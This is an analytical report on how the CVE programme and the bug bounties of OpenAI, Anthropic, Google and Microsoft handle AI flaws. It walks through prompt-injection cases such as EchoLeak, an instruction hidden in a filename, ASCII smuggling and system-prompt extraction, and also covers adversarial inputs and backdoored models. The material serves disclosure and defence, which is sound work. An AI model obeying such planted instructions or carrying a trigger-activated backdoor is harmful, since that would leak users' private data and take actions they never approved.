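In doubtful cases, rule 4.4.3 favours assigning a CVE ID so that people can at least identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus later forms about that kind of issue, the programme must consider whether to change its rules. This is a sensible way to deal with new kinds of flaw, and on its own it would admit a good many AI cases. But it applies only when the CNA making the decision is in doubt, so it doesn't affect a company that is sure its model's behaviour is only a safety problem. The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies is stricter on one point, as it instructs participants not to assign an ID when a vulnerable installation is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world security relevance.

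### One flaw or many

A flaw in an AI model may affect hundreds of applications. Under the CVE rules, products that contain the same vulnerable code share one ID. If products have similar flaws in separate code, each flaw should get its own ID.

Rule 4.2.14 applies when one product is vulnerable because it relies on the functions of another. If there is a secure way to use those functions, the CNA assigns a separate CVE ID to each product that uses them insecurely. Otherwise, it assigns a single ID to all the cases together.

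For indirect prompt injection, the number of IDs therefore depends on whether an application can use a model safely. If an e-mail assistant is safe as long as it asks for approval before sending anything, each assistant that omits this step has its own vulnerability, which its maker can be expected to fix. But if no design makes it safe for a model to read a stranger's e-mail, the makers have not made separate mistakes, and one ID should cover all the assistants. Engineers disagree about how much protection such safeguards can provide. When the CNA is uncertain, the rules recommend separate IDs, which in practice directs attention to the applications.

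### First refusal and the 72 hours

Because of the right of first refusal, a developer that is also a CNA usually judges reports about its own product, though others can review its decision. If the flaw is public and the developer has announced in advance that it will not assign an ID, refuses within 72 hours or stays silent for 72 hours, the case goes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID as quickly as possible, and no later than 72 hours after the Root learned of the refusal. OpenAI's stated policy of not assigning IDs to jailbreaks looks like an announcement in advance, so a published jailbreak could in principle reach a Root, which would have to apply the same rules on filters and policies.

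If the finder has kept the flaw confidential and the developer decides that it is not a vulnerability, the finder has to use the CVE programme's dispute procedure. If the developer agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability but declines to assign it a CVE ID, another CNA with a suitable scope may do so, or the finder can turn to a CNA of last resort. CNAs must respond to requests promptly, but the rules set no 72-hour limit for private reports. A researcher who keeps a flaw private, as is customary, can therefore wait longer for a decision than one who publishes it.

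The 72-hour deadline is also weaker than it appears. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe a dispute over a reported issue that the supplier did not at first regard as a vulnerability. A second CNA complained on the researcher's behalf to MITRE, acting as a top-level Root, and eventually published the record itself. The Board explained that the 72 hours begin only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, and acknowledged that ambiguous wording had contributed to the misunderstanding. This makes little difference for ordinary bugs, because the determination is usually quick. But whether an AI flaw counts as a vulnerability is often the whole dispute, so the 72 hours may not begin until the dispute is over.

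Since August 2026, a CNA has had to offer a way to request a CVE ID without terms that restrict the steps needed to assign the ID and publish the record. A CNA that does not offer this effectively gives up its right of first refusal. A company that accepts reports only through a bounty programme whose terms prevent publication could therefore lose the first decision to another CNA.

When the parties still disagree after publication, the programme can mark a record as disputed and explain why. In October 2025, some board members wanted a group with several perspectives to settle disputes that never end. Others thought it more useful to leave both views in the record and let each organisation decide according to its own circumstances. Leaving both views seems better suited to arguments about implicit policy, where an assistant's behaviour may be dangerous in a hospital and harmless in a games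 company. It is less helpful to an administrator who only wants to know whether to install an update.

### The AI Working Group and its playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to produce more specific guidance for AI since 2024. Its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August describe how a few informal meetings after a conference had become a working group before the Board had voted on one or seen a charter. CNAs of last resort kept receiving the same kinds of question, and the group planned to collect examples and use them to derive "guardrails", or limits on what should get a CVE ID.

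The group had little trouble with conventional bugs in AI tools. It was less sure whether poor output could be a vulnerability, and whether it mattered that a customer had used a product trained on medical conditions to make business decisions. It was also unsure how to describe the affected version of a service that changes every day. The 2026 rules answer some of these questions. Bad business advice with no security impact does not belong on the CVE List, whatever the model was trained for. A CVE record can use dates to identify the affected versions of a service that changes daily.

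By December, the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on what was "CVE-able" in AI technology. A Board member urged the programme to define its guardrails quickly, because outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope of CVE in AI and create inconsistencies. The programme's design gave this worry some basis. Hundreds of organisations assign CVE numbers, and most of the relevant rules are only recommendations, so these organisations can settle a question in practice before the Board does.

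The survey asked members whether they would assign an ID in specific cases. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January report "surprisingly mixed results". They give no figures, so it is unclear whether members split evenly or a minority objected to a few cases. Even so, people who had joined a group on this subject could not agree on how to apply the existing rules. The group turned to more basic work, including the difference between a model, a system, an architecture and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

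According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January, Board members had asked for more varied participation and early feedback so that formal guidance would not surprise the community. On 18 February, the group published a blog post on assigning IDs to AI-related vulnerabilities. It also worked with a parallel group at the Common Weakness Enumeration, the catalogue of types of mistake, on issues described as "grey areas" in the CVE Program's minutes for 19 February.

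In April 2025, the group expected to review the first draft of a longer playbook on 12 May, together with a proposal for AI tags on records (CVE Program, 2025). Minutes from the middle of the year give July as the new date for the first draft. The Board discussed a draft on 1 October (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The draft was for organisations that release products containing AI, and it concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in deserialisation, the process by which a program turns a stored file back into a working model. The malicious model file in the earlier example exploits this kind of bug. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications of AI models and not in the models themselves.

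The Board had not yet decided whether to issue the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it wanted a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. Members also supported publishing case studies of CVE assignments, which might help more than another definition. It is unclear whether the programme published a final playbook. The August 2026 rules recommend several documents to CNAs, but not an AI playbook.

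The people who catalogue weaknesses have also found it hard to draw the distinction the Board wanted. Prompt injection, for example, is hard to describe without describing the attack. CWE's April 2026 category, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, has only four members. One of them, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", treats the problem as a failure to make input safe before it reaches the model. According to an accompanying note, common AI attacks are still difficult to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses.

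The same note argues against drawing too sharp a line between AI and other software. Most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, and it matters little whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data. A model's learned tendency to follow planted instructions can therefore be a weakness even if the surrounding code is correct. But the note also says that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve common weaknesses in the software around the model. CNAs can apply their existing rules to those reports without deciding what a flaw in a model is.

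By July 2026, handling the bugs that AI finds in other software had become a more urgent problem for the CVE programme. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, where participants mostly discussed duplicate reports, false positives and exhausted maintainers. Some mentioned prompt attacks and data leaks as new risks, but the forum did not address which failures of an AI system should get a CVE number.

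## Whether a flaw belongs to the model or to the application around it

The AI working group's draft playbook attributed most problems to the applications of AI models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further, arguing that a model should almost never get a CVE ID. The distinction matters to anyone reporting a flaw, because different companies often make the model and the application. Microsoft, for instance, tells participants in its AI bounty programme to send vulnerabilities in the OpenAI model to OpenAI. A researcher who gets a Microsoft assistant to leak a file may have to work out which company's product is at fault before reporting the leak.

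### NVIDIA's argument

A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights. It does nothing until a framework, a software library such as TensorFlow, loads the file and runs the calculations. An application then controls who can send the model requests and what happens to its answers. NVIDIA argues that vulnerabilities lie in this surrounding software. When someone proposes a CVE ID for a model, NVIDIA expects the underlying problem to be a bug in the framework or application, a supply-chain problem such as tampered weights, or a statistical behaviour such as bias. It would give CVE IDs to the bugs and handle the rest in other ways.

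The case against assigning CVE IDs to models rests on three claims. The first is that a model under attack is still working as designed, because it applies its weights to whatever input it receives. The second is that all models share the weaknesses that attackers exploit, so no particular model is at fault. The third is that a CVE ID would not help anyone fix the problem, since it would only record that a known type of attack works.

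NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a query, an attacker can write text that makes the site's responses reveal the contents of the database one bit at a time. The database runs every query correctly, so the bug is in the website, which lets a stranger write queries.

The same reasoning covers most known attacks. If a service lets someone send a model unlimited requests and see its exact probabilities along with its answers, they can collect enough data to train a copy, and NVIDIA blames the service. When an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture of a stop sign and the model classifies it as a speed limit sign, NVIDIA blames the application, which should have detected or limited such inputs. For a malicious model file, NVIDIA blames the file format or the program that loads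 it.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately backdoored models. An attacker who can insert material into the training data may be able to implant a backdoor that makes an image classifier, for example, mislabel every picture containing a hidden trigger. The compromise is specific to one set of weights, and anyone can reproduce it. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE ID, though it thinks that checking where data and models come from often handles the problem better.

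### Does the model work as designed?

Whether a model works as designed depends on how one describes the design. A word processor with a buffer overflow runs exactly as its code is written, but people call the overflow a bug because nobody wanted the program to behave that way. Similarly, a developer may train an assistant to put its user's wishes above instructions in a stranger's e-mail. If the assistant follows the e-mail instead, it has failed at something its developer designed it to do, even though it did all the arithmetic correctly.

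The comparison with SQL injection is also imperfect. A website can send a database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A programmer who fails to do this has made an avoidable mistake. Language models offer no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. An application's developer can limit the damage by restricting what the model may do, but cannot guarantee that it will ignore a planted instruction.

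NVIDIA also relies only on the narrower half of the CVE definition. The other half, on violations of a security policy, could cover a model's learned behaviour even if the surrounding code has no errors.

Some of the remedies also involve changing the model. For example, NVIDIA recommends differential privacy to stop attackers from recovering training data, and describes it as a protection for the wider system. But engineers often apply differential privacy during training, by adding random noise that limits how much the model learns from any one record. The company that trains the model has to do this, because an application developer who receives the finished weights cannot.

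CERT/CC treated misclassification by machine-learning systems as a vulnerability in its March 2020 note VU#425163. It called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm" that people use to train neural networks, and did not attribute it to a particular model or application.

That algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. An attacker can use similar mathematics to adjust an input so that the errors increase. The attacker starts with an input that a trained classifier labels one way and looks for a slightly different input that gets another label of the attacker's choosing. If the input is a photograph, the two versions may look identical to a person. According to CERT/CC, an attacker who knows something about the training data, the trained model or the data it works on can always succeed with enough effort. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this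 took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

CERT/CC's examples included spectacle frames that made a facial recognition system identify the wrong person, and stickers on a closed road course that made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. It knew of no specific practical solution. The only well-tested defence was adversarial training, which means training the model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to resist them. This makes attacks much harder but not impossible. CERT/CC warned that cleaning up inputs before they reach the model fails if the attacker knows about it, which casts doubt on NVIDIA's expectation that the application can catch hostile inputs. But CERT/CC also recommended placing the model inside a system with other defences, as with any software.

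The note names no suppliers, and CERT/CC notified none, because the problem was not specific to any product. It has no CVE ID, and its severity fields are blank apart from a score of zero. NVIDIA could fairly cite it as an entry that describes a real weakness but gives an administrator nothing to look up.

### Are the weaknesses common to all models?

The CVE rules do not withhold an ID because every model has the same weakness. Under rule 4.2.14, a weakness that no product can avoid still gets a single ID. NVIDIA's objection is stronger as a practical point, because a record that named every language model would not help anyone decide which to avoid. The Common Weakness Enumeration seems a better place for such a problem.

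The same rule calls for separate IDs if the shared function can be used securely, and people can disagree about whether it can, as a dispute over ordinary software shows. Anthropic designed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. One of its methods starts a program on the user's computer and exchanges text with it. The security company OX Security reports in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that attackers could exploit this design to run commands on other people's systems, and that its research led to more than ten CVE IDs rated high or critical.

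According to OX Security, Anthropic confirmed that the behaviour was intended and declined to change the protocol. Anthropic considered the method a secure default and held developers responsible for making inputs safe. If Anthropic is right, separate IDs for the affected products are correct, and each developer has something to fix. OX Security says the flaws have a single root cause. It sells a product that detects the affected configurations, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The same disagreement could arise over language models, whose developers can always tell application makers to add more safeguards.

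Research on the components of AI systems partly supports NVIDIA. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, written for RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined generative AI systems from the training data through the model's layers to the user interfaces. They identified 31 classes of vulnerability and found that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws. Many come from the data, the architecture or the training goals, so they can persist across model versions, and developers can only partly patch them.

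Unlike NVIDIA, Alhajjar and colleagues judge that vulnerabilities associated with training data carry the greatest overall risk. Application makers usually cannot change that data. The study also found major exposure at the points where users and outside documents supply text, and application makers do control those points. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend clear criteria for cataloguing AI vulnerabilities and fitting them into existing vulnerability management. Their 31 classes are types of weakness, so they are closer to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration than to individual CVE records.

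Models also differ in how well they resist a given attack. On 25 November 2026, Amazon published CVE-2026-136267, a record of a flaw in Kiro Web, a service where coding agents work in a hosted development environment. The record is listed under the Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. An attacker could plant content that ran commands in a customer's environment when the agent repeated it to the user. The flaw depended on the agent running certain models, and the record gives five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

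Kiro Web is bad evidence for the claim that all models share the same weaknesses, since users of other models were apparently not exposed in the same way. But it supports NVIDIA's view of where the ID belongs. Amazon listed its own service as the affected product, rather than DeepSeek v3.2 or the other models, and fixed the problem without any action from customers.

The security company FireTail tested several AI assistants with ASCII smuggling, which hides commands in text using characters that people cannot see. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, the attack worked on Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it. Google replied that the attack could only lead to social engineering, meaning that it would still have to trick a person, and that a fix would not make users less prone to such tricks.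 TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reported that FireTail's researcher was concerned about Gemini's access to e-mail and other Workspace applications.

The test compared whole products, so it does not show whether the resistant assistants had better models or removed invisible characters before the text reached the model. Either way, the weakness was not common to all assistants, since three suppliers had evidently found a way to prevent it.

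### Would a CVE ID help anyone?

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records a flaw in an e-mail filter from the security company Proofpoint. Cattell and colleagues call it the first CVE issued for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. The filter added spam scores to message headers, the technical lines most readers never see. An attacker could collect these scores, use them to train a copy of the filter, and study the copy to write e-mails that the real filter would rate favourably.

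NIST published the entry on 30 March 2020, and Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how much the flaw mattered. Proofpoint said the copied scores were an interim result that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient. It rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10. Cattell and colleagues also had doubts, because building a useful copy takes a very large number of scored examples.

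Proofpoint nevertheless acknowledged that the flaw affected all versions of the product and suggested two changes to customers. They could reject messages to non-existent addresses, so that other mail servers would not send back bounce messages containing the scores, or remove the scores from the headers altogether. The CVE ID therefore led to practical advice. But both changes were to the software around the model, and the CVE record named the e-mail product, so NVIDIA could accept this CVE without changing its argument. The case fits NVIDIA's account of model copying, in which the service reveals too much.

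Cattell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the security company Skylight Cyber found a vulnerability in Cylance's malware detection system. CERT/CC published a note on it, but nobody assigned it a CVE ID. The two cases are too few to reveal a consistent policy, but they show that a flaw in a learned filter may or may not get a CVE ID.

NVIDIA's exception for backdoors raises a harder problem for its argument, because a backdoored model also applies its weights exactly as training left them. If working as designed were enough to disqualify a flaw, it would disqualify backdoors too. NVIDIA makes the exception because the compromised weights are specific and identifiable. With a CVE ID, people who had downloaded the model could check whether they had the compromised copy and stop using it, even if nobody could repair it.

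A model might learn by accident to disable a safety check whenever a certain phrase appears. If the behaviour is reproducible and specific to one set of weights, users need the same information about it as they would about a deliberate backdoor. NVIDIA can reasonably answer that most bad behaviour in models is more diffuse than this, and that a list of every model's weaknesses would be endless. But that is a reason to require that a flaw be specific and reproducible, rather than a reason to exclude models.

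Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix also has drawbacks. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) discussed how hard it is to apply coordinated disclosure to AI flaws that have no patch. Several felt that AI vulnerabilities attract more attention than ordinary ones, and that this discourages companies from disclosing them. The report adds that companies may even prefer not to look for them. A public ID for a model could discourage companies further, although it would also make it harder for them to stay silent about a flaw once outsiders had found it.

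### Prompt injection

A prompt injection usually does serious damage only if the model follows the planted text and the application gives it the means to do harm, so it is hard to assign the flaw to one or the other. Microsoft has had to decide many such cases, and its rules have changed over time. By November 2019 it had a guide to sorting reports of AI flaws, written by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) as a supplement to the "bug bar", the scale its engineers use to rate security bugs.

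Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) added three categories to the company's severity classification. *Inference manipulation* meant changing a model's response to a particular request. *Model manipulation* meant tampering with the model or its data during training. *Inferential information disclosure* meant using a model's answers to work out confidential information, such as its training data or weights.

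Under Microsoft's 2023 rule, the ability to inject part of a prompt was "not in itself a vulnerability". It became one only if the injected text substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Adding irrelevant information did not count. Microsoft also excluded cases in which only the attacker would see the manipulated response. It encouraged researchers to report those through the product's ordinary feedback channel, like other bugs that do not affect security.

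The current rule depends more on the consequences. Microsoft now defines prompt injection as a vulnerability in which injected instructions lead to unintended output with "a specific security impact". It rates the flaw critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything, and important if the user has to click on something. Microsoft lists content problems, such as hate speech or unfair treatment, separately and without severity ratings.

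Microsoft's categories cover many of the attacks that NVIDIA discusses:

| Attack | Where NVIDIA places the fault | Microsoft's current treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model through its answers | The service that allows unlimited requests or reveals too much | Critical if the model is confidential |
| Reconstructing training data | The system that fails to protect the data | Important if the data is confidential |
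| Altering an input to cause a wrong output | The application that fails to detect or limit such inputs | Critical or important if it exposes another user's data or privileges |
| Poisoning training data to create a backdoor | Possibly the model, if someone did it deliberately | No separate category, though the 2023 version had one |

Microsoft and NVIDIA disagree less than it might appear from the table, because they are addressing different questions. Microsoft rates the severity of flaws in its products and services, so it can rate model theft as critical without deciding whether the weights or the surrounding service caused it. NVIDIA is asking which product a public record should name.

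Microsoft's treatment of system prompts, the hidden instructions that an application's developer gives a model, has changed more sharply. In 2023, Microsoft listed extracting a system prompt as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. It now says that this is not a vulnerability. Others still assign CVE IDs for it. On 11 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck published CVE-2026-126767 because users of OpsTree REMS could get its chat assistant to reveal its system prompt. VulnCheck rated the flaw medium and argued that the leaked instructions could help attackers write further injections.

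VulnCheck classified the flaw under CWE-1427, the Common Weakness Enumeration entry for failing to make input safe before it reaches a language model. The entry describes a product that builds prompts from outside data so that the model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. This wording places the mistake in the application, but the entry also lists training as a stage where the weakness can arise, if the developer does not prepare the model for malicious input.

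CWE-1427 does not cover every prompt injection. According to its guidance, a different root cause may lie behind jailbreaks and indirect injections, in which the application takes text from a source it should not have trusted. The examples that worry security teams most may therefore belong under another entry. By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427, and at least one of them looks like a mistake. That record describes a flaw in how IBM's operating system IBM i finds its software libraries and does not mention a language model. IBM may have meant CWE-427, which covers unsafe search paths. A count based on this label would therefore include some unrelated flaws and miss some prompt injections.

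### One accepted injection and one refused

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's e-mails and documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract data with a single e-mail, without the victim clicking on anything. Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with private material when it searched for information relevant to a user's question. The attack then got past several defences, including a filter Microsoft had trained to recognise injections and a measure that removed suspicious links.

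Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft assigned it CVE-2025-32711 and described it as "AI command injection". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not have to install anything. Aim Labs argued that an e-mail from an outsider should never have been able to affect how Copilot handled privileged data. Aim Labs was criticizing how the application mixed its sources, but the attack also needed a model that would follow the e-mail's instructions.

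EchoLeak got past a filter that was bound to be imperfect. The CVE rules generally do not count that as a vulnerability, but EchoLeak qualified because it leaked data. The same approach explains several CVE IDs for Copilot in 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) describes CVE-2026-26133, a flaw from March that let hidden instructions manipulate Copilot's summaries and disclose information. In June, the security company Varonis disclosed an attack that combined three weaknesses, none of them very worrying alone. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* reports that Microsoft rated the attack critical and gave it one ID, CVE-2026-42824.

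Attacks like these suggest that a flaw often has no single location. The CVE Program recommends treating interdependent conditions as one vulnerability, such as a buffer overflow that happens only after another programming error. A model's following of instructions in an e-mail and an application's sending of data out can be interdependent in the same way, since blocking either one stops the leak. In practice, the CVE ID goes to the product whose supplier accepts responsibility for the leak, usually the application.

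In October 2025, Microsoft refused a report from the security company Tenable about GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. Tenable had found that the assistant included file names in its prompt. If an attacker gave a file a name that read like an instruction, the assistant could follow it and run code that sent data from the programmer's computer to an outside website. Tenable acknowledged in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* that the attack did not always work and that the user had to approve some of the steps.

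Microsoft replied that the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, a feature that asks programmers whether they trust the files in a folder. On this view, someone who declares a folder safe accepts the risk of its contents. Tenable pointed out that the attacker could put the file in a shared project before the victim downloaded it. Programmers might also approve actions quickly without fully understanding them, especially routine ones such as running a project's set-up program. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October. Two days later Microsoft said it was sharing the data with its engineers, but Tenable's advisory still states there will be no fix.

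Microsoft has the better argument if Workspace Trust clearly warns users what an AI assistant may do. Programmers have long known that running a stranger's code is dangerous, but it is much less obvious that an assistant may follow instructions in a file's name. Someone might trust a folder in order to read the code, without realising that a greeting to the assistant could start the attack. The need for user approval cannot by itself explain Microsoft's refusal, because its own classification allows a prompt injection to count as a vulnerability when the user has to click. The refusal depends on treating the user's trust in the folder as trust in every instruction inside it.

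The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older guide to disputes, notes that one person's vulnerability is "another person's intended functionality". Microsoft accepted in the EchoLeak case that an outsider's e-mail should not control its assistant, but in the Copilot Chat case it considered the attacker's file something the user had allowed in. Both attacks relied on a model that followed planted text, so the model's behaviour did not determine which one counted as a vulnerability.

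### How many AI flaws have CVE IDs

The CVE list contains far more conventional bugs in AI software than flaws related to attacks on models. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) analysed about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 using a system of AI agents, some of which proposed classifications while others criticised them. The system classified each record as unrelated to AI, a traditional vulnerability in the AI supply chain, or a flaw with implications for attacks on AI itself. It then matched the last group to NIST's classification of such attacks.

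About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Traditional supply-chain vulnerabilities made up 1.05% of all records, and attacks on AI made up 0.52%, or about 670. Maugeri found that the list began to include more of these attacks from 2024 onwards, but that some of the types in NIST's classification were still underrepresented.

The two-to-one ratio only weakly supports NVIDIA's claim that most vulnerabilities are in the surrounding software, because the rules and the people who apply them favour software flaws over model flaws. A model flaw that a CNA rejects, or that nobody reports, does not appear in the data. Some classifications may also be wrong, since CVE descriptions are often short. Maugeri recommends that future studies use the full text of suppliers' advisories and more advanced language models.

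In 2026 the security company Expel counted by supplier instead. It was tracking more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs from 50 AI suppliers and found evidence that 4.2% had been exploited. This method includes ordinary bugs in an AI company's software but can miss a prompt injection in a product from a company outside the 50. Neither study can show how often suppliers turn down reports like Tenable's.

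## What AI developers agree to receive

Tenable reported its finding before learning that Microsoft would not fix it. Developers also refuse whole classes of report in advance, through the scope clause of a disclosure policy, which lists what they accept and reject. A finder can often use this clause to predict which team will read a report and whether it could earn a reward. The clause can also affect the finder's legal position.

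OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a security channel and some other route for safety concerns.

| Developer | Security channel takes | Safety channel takes | Refused | Reward | May the reporter publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Technical flaws that threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns | Security: up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. Safety: up to $7,500 | Yes, after a fix and on a timeline agreed with OpenAI |
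| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Universal jailbreaks about biological threats, hacking-related jailbreaks of one model, and other concerns by e-mail | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations in the security bounty | Up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak | Security flaws: yes, after written confirmation. Paid biological jailbreaks: only with Anthropic's consent |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or steal a model | Content concerns, through a feedback function in each product | Jailbreaks and alignment issues in the reward programme | Up to $30,000 | The earlier abuse rules had no clause on publication |

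OpenAI's safety channel mainly accepts reports of agents that do harm, Anthropic's mainly accepts jailbreaks, and Google's is part of the product's ordinary feedback system. Someone with a jailbreak that works on all three companies' models would have to approach each company differently.

### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI used to exclude almost all safety issues from its bug bounties. In its mid-2024 rules, it explained that model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model. It made an exception for outputs with a directly verifiable security impact on a covered service.

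OpenAI put a warning in capitals above its list of exclusions, telling readers to stop and not to skim. The exclusions suggest which reports it wanted to avoid. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT to pretend to be a computer, receive an invented list of files and report a break-in. ChatGPT also had a normal feature that ran real code in a sandbox, an isolated environment built for the purpose. OpenAI therefore required anyone who believed they had escaped the sandbox to include the output of a command that identifies the machine.

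On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The first listed category is agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses text to take control of a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the user's information. To qualify, the attack has to work at least 50% of the time.

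This threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating attacks they cannot reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. If a hidden instruction in an e-mail hijacks an agent one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 22 of these e-mails has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify a number of trials. An attack that works 40% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding in at least five of ten trials, so a borderline report can pass or fail by luck.

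Of the five standard cases, the malicious model file belongs in the security bounty if OpenAI's own software loads it. The e-mail leak fits the safety bounty if it is reliable enough. The overreaching agent also fits the safety bounty, because OpenAI accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents, even without an attacker, if the reporter can point to plausible and material harm. The universal jailbreak is out of scope in both programmes, though OpenAI invites selected researchers to private campaigns on particular harms, such as its biology bounty. The unfair ranking has no category, so its finder would have to ask for an exception and propose a discrete fix.

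OpenAI also accepts reports in two categories that protect the company itself: outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans or controls on automated use. A model's answer can therefore be in scope if it exposes OpenAI's secrets, but usually not if it explains how to make a poison. A practical argument for the difference is that it is easier to verify that a secret has leaked than to judge how much a dangerous answer would help someone.

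The same team of reviewers may move a report from one bounty to the other, which can greatly change the reward. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety programme started with a maximum reward of $7,500. To earn it, a finding had to be severe and consistently reproducible, and the report had to recommend clear steps or mitigations. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000.

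The e-mail leak could go to either programme. OpenAI's security bounty covers problems that give users access to data beyond their permissions, and the stranger in this case obtains private e-mail without permission. But the stranger does so by hijacking an agent, which is the first item on the safety list. OpenAI decides according to "scope and ownership", so the choice of programme may depend on which of its teams is responsible for the fix.

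A flaw accepted by either bounty does not automatically get a CVE ID. Under its CVE policy, OpenAI assigns IDs only to exploitable flaws that outsiders report and that it considers important. Since it generally assigns none to flaws on its own servers, it could accept a report of the e-mail leak, pay for it and fix the flaw without creating a public record. Microsoft and Amazon did assign IDs to comparable flaws, EchoLeak and the one in Kiro Web respectively, even though customers had nothing to install.

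OpenAI also assigns no IDs for misconfigurations or for "defense-in-depth" fixes, which add a further layer of protection. Excluding misconfigurations is in tension with the CVE rules, which recommend treating an insecure default setting as a vulnerability. If OpenAI shipped an unsafe setting as the default, a finder could reasonably argue that it should get an ID.

### Anthropic's separate routes for jailbreaks

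Anthropic limits its main bug bounty to infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 rules, published through the bounty company HackerOne, exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but Anthropic asks people to report these by e-mail with enough detail to reproduce them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, makes the same request but gives a different e-mail address.

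Anthropic also has channels for the jailbreaks that worry it most. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats, but only from accepted applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. People outside the programme can use a form described in *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. In 2026 Anthropic added a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking, along with a draft scale for rating their severity. A jailbreak that produces advice on stalking an ex-partner fits none of these programmes, so its finder would have to report it by e-mail.

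The bounty rules do not mention prompt injection, so the e-mail leak is hard to classify. Anthropic excludes issues with model responses, which include the assistant obeying a stranger, but the private e-mail leaves the system through infrastructure and code. A careful reporter would probably describe the leak and say little about the model.

Anthropic is more specific about Claude Code, its agent for programmers. It accepts reports of ways to bypass the prompt that asks for permission before running a command, but warns that it will probably close many of them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. It refuses reports about a mode in which the user lets the agent edit files without asking. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible if other software on the computer runs those files. Microsoft gave a similar reason for refusing Tenable's report. Anthropic has the stronger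 case if its users understand that permission to edit a file can amount to permission to run code.

Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it only to describe a security risk more clearly in its documentation. The payment is small, but by offering it Anthropic recognises that a warning can be useful even when the product stays the same.

### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

Google set out detailed criteria for AI flaws in October 2023, when it extended a programme for "abuse risks". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe these risks as product features that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. One example is a convenient feature that lets users of a social network look up their contacts. Without a limit on look-ups, a spammer can use it to build a database of users. Google observed that the answer is often to protect such a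 feature from large-scale misuse rather than disable it.

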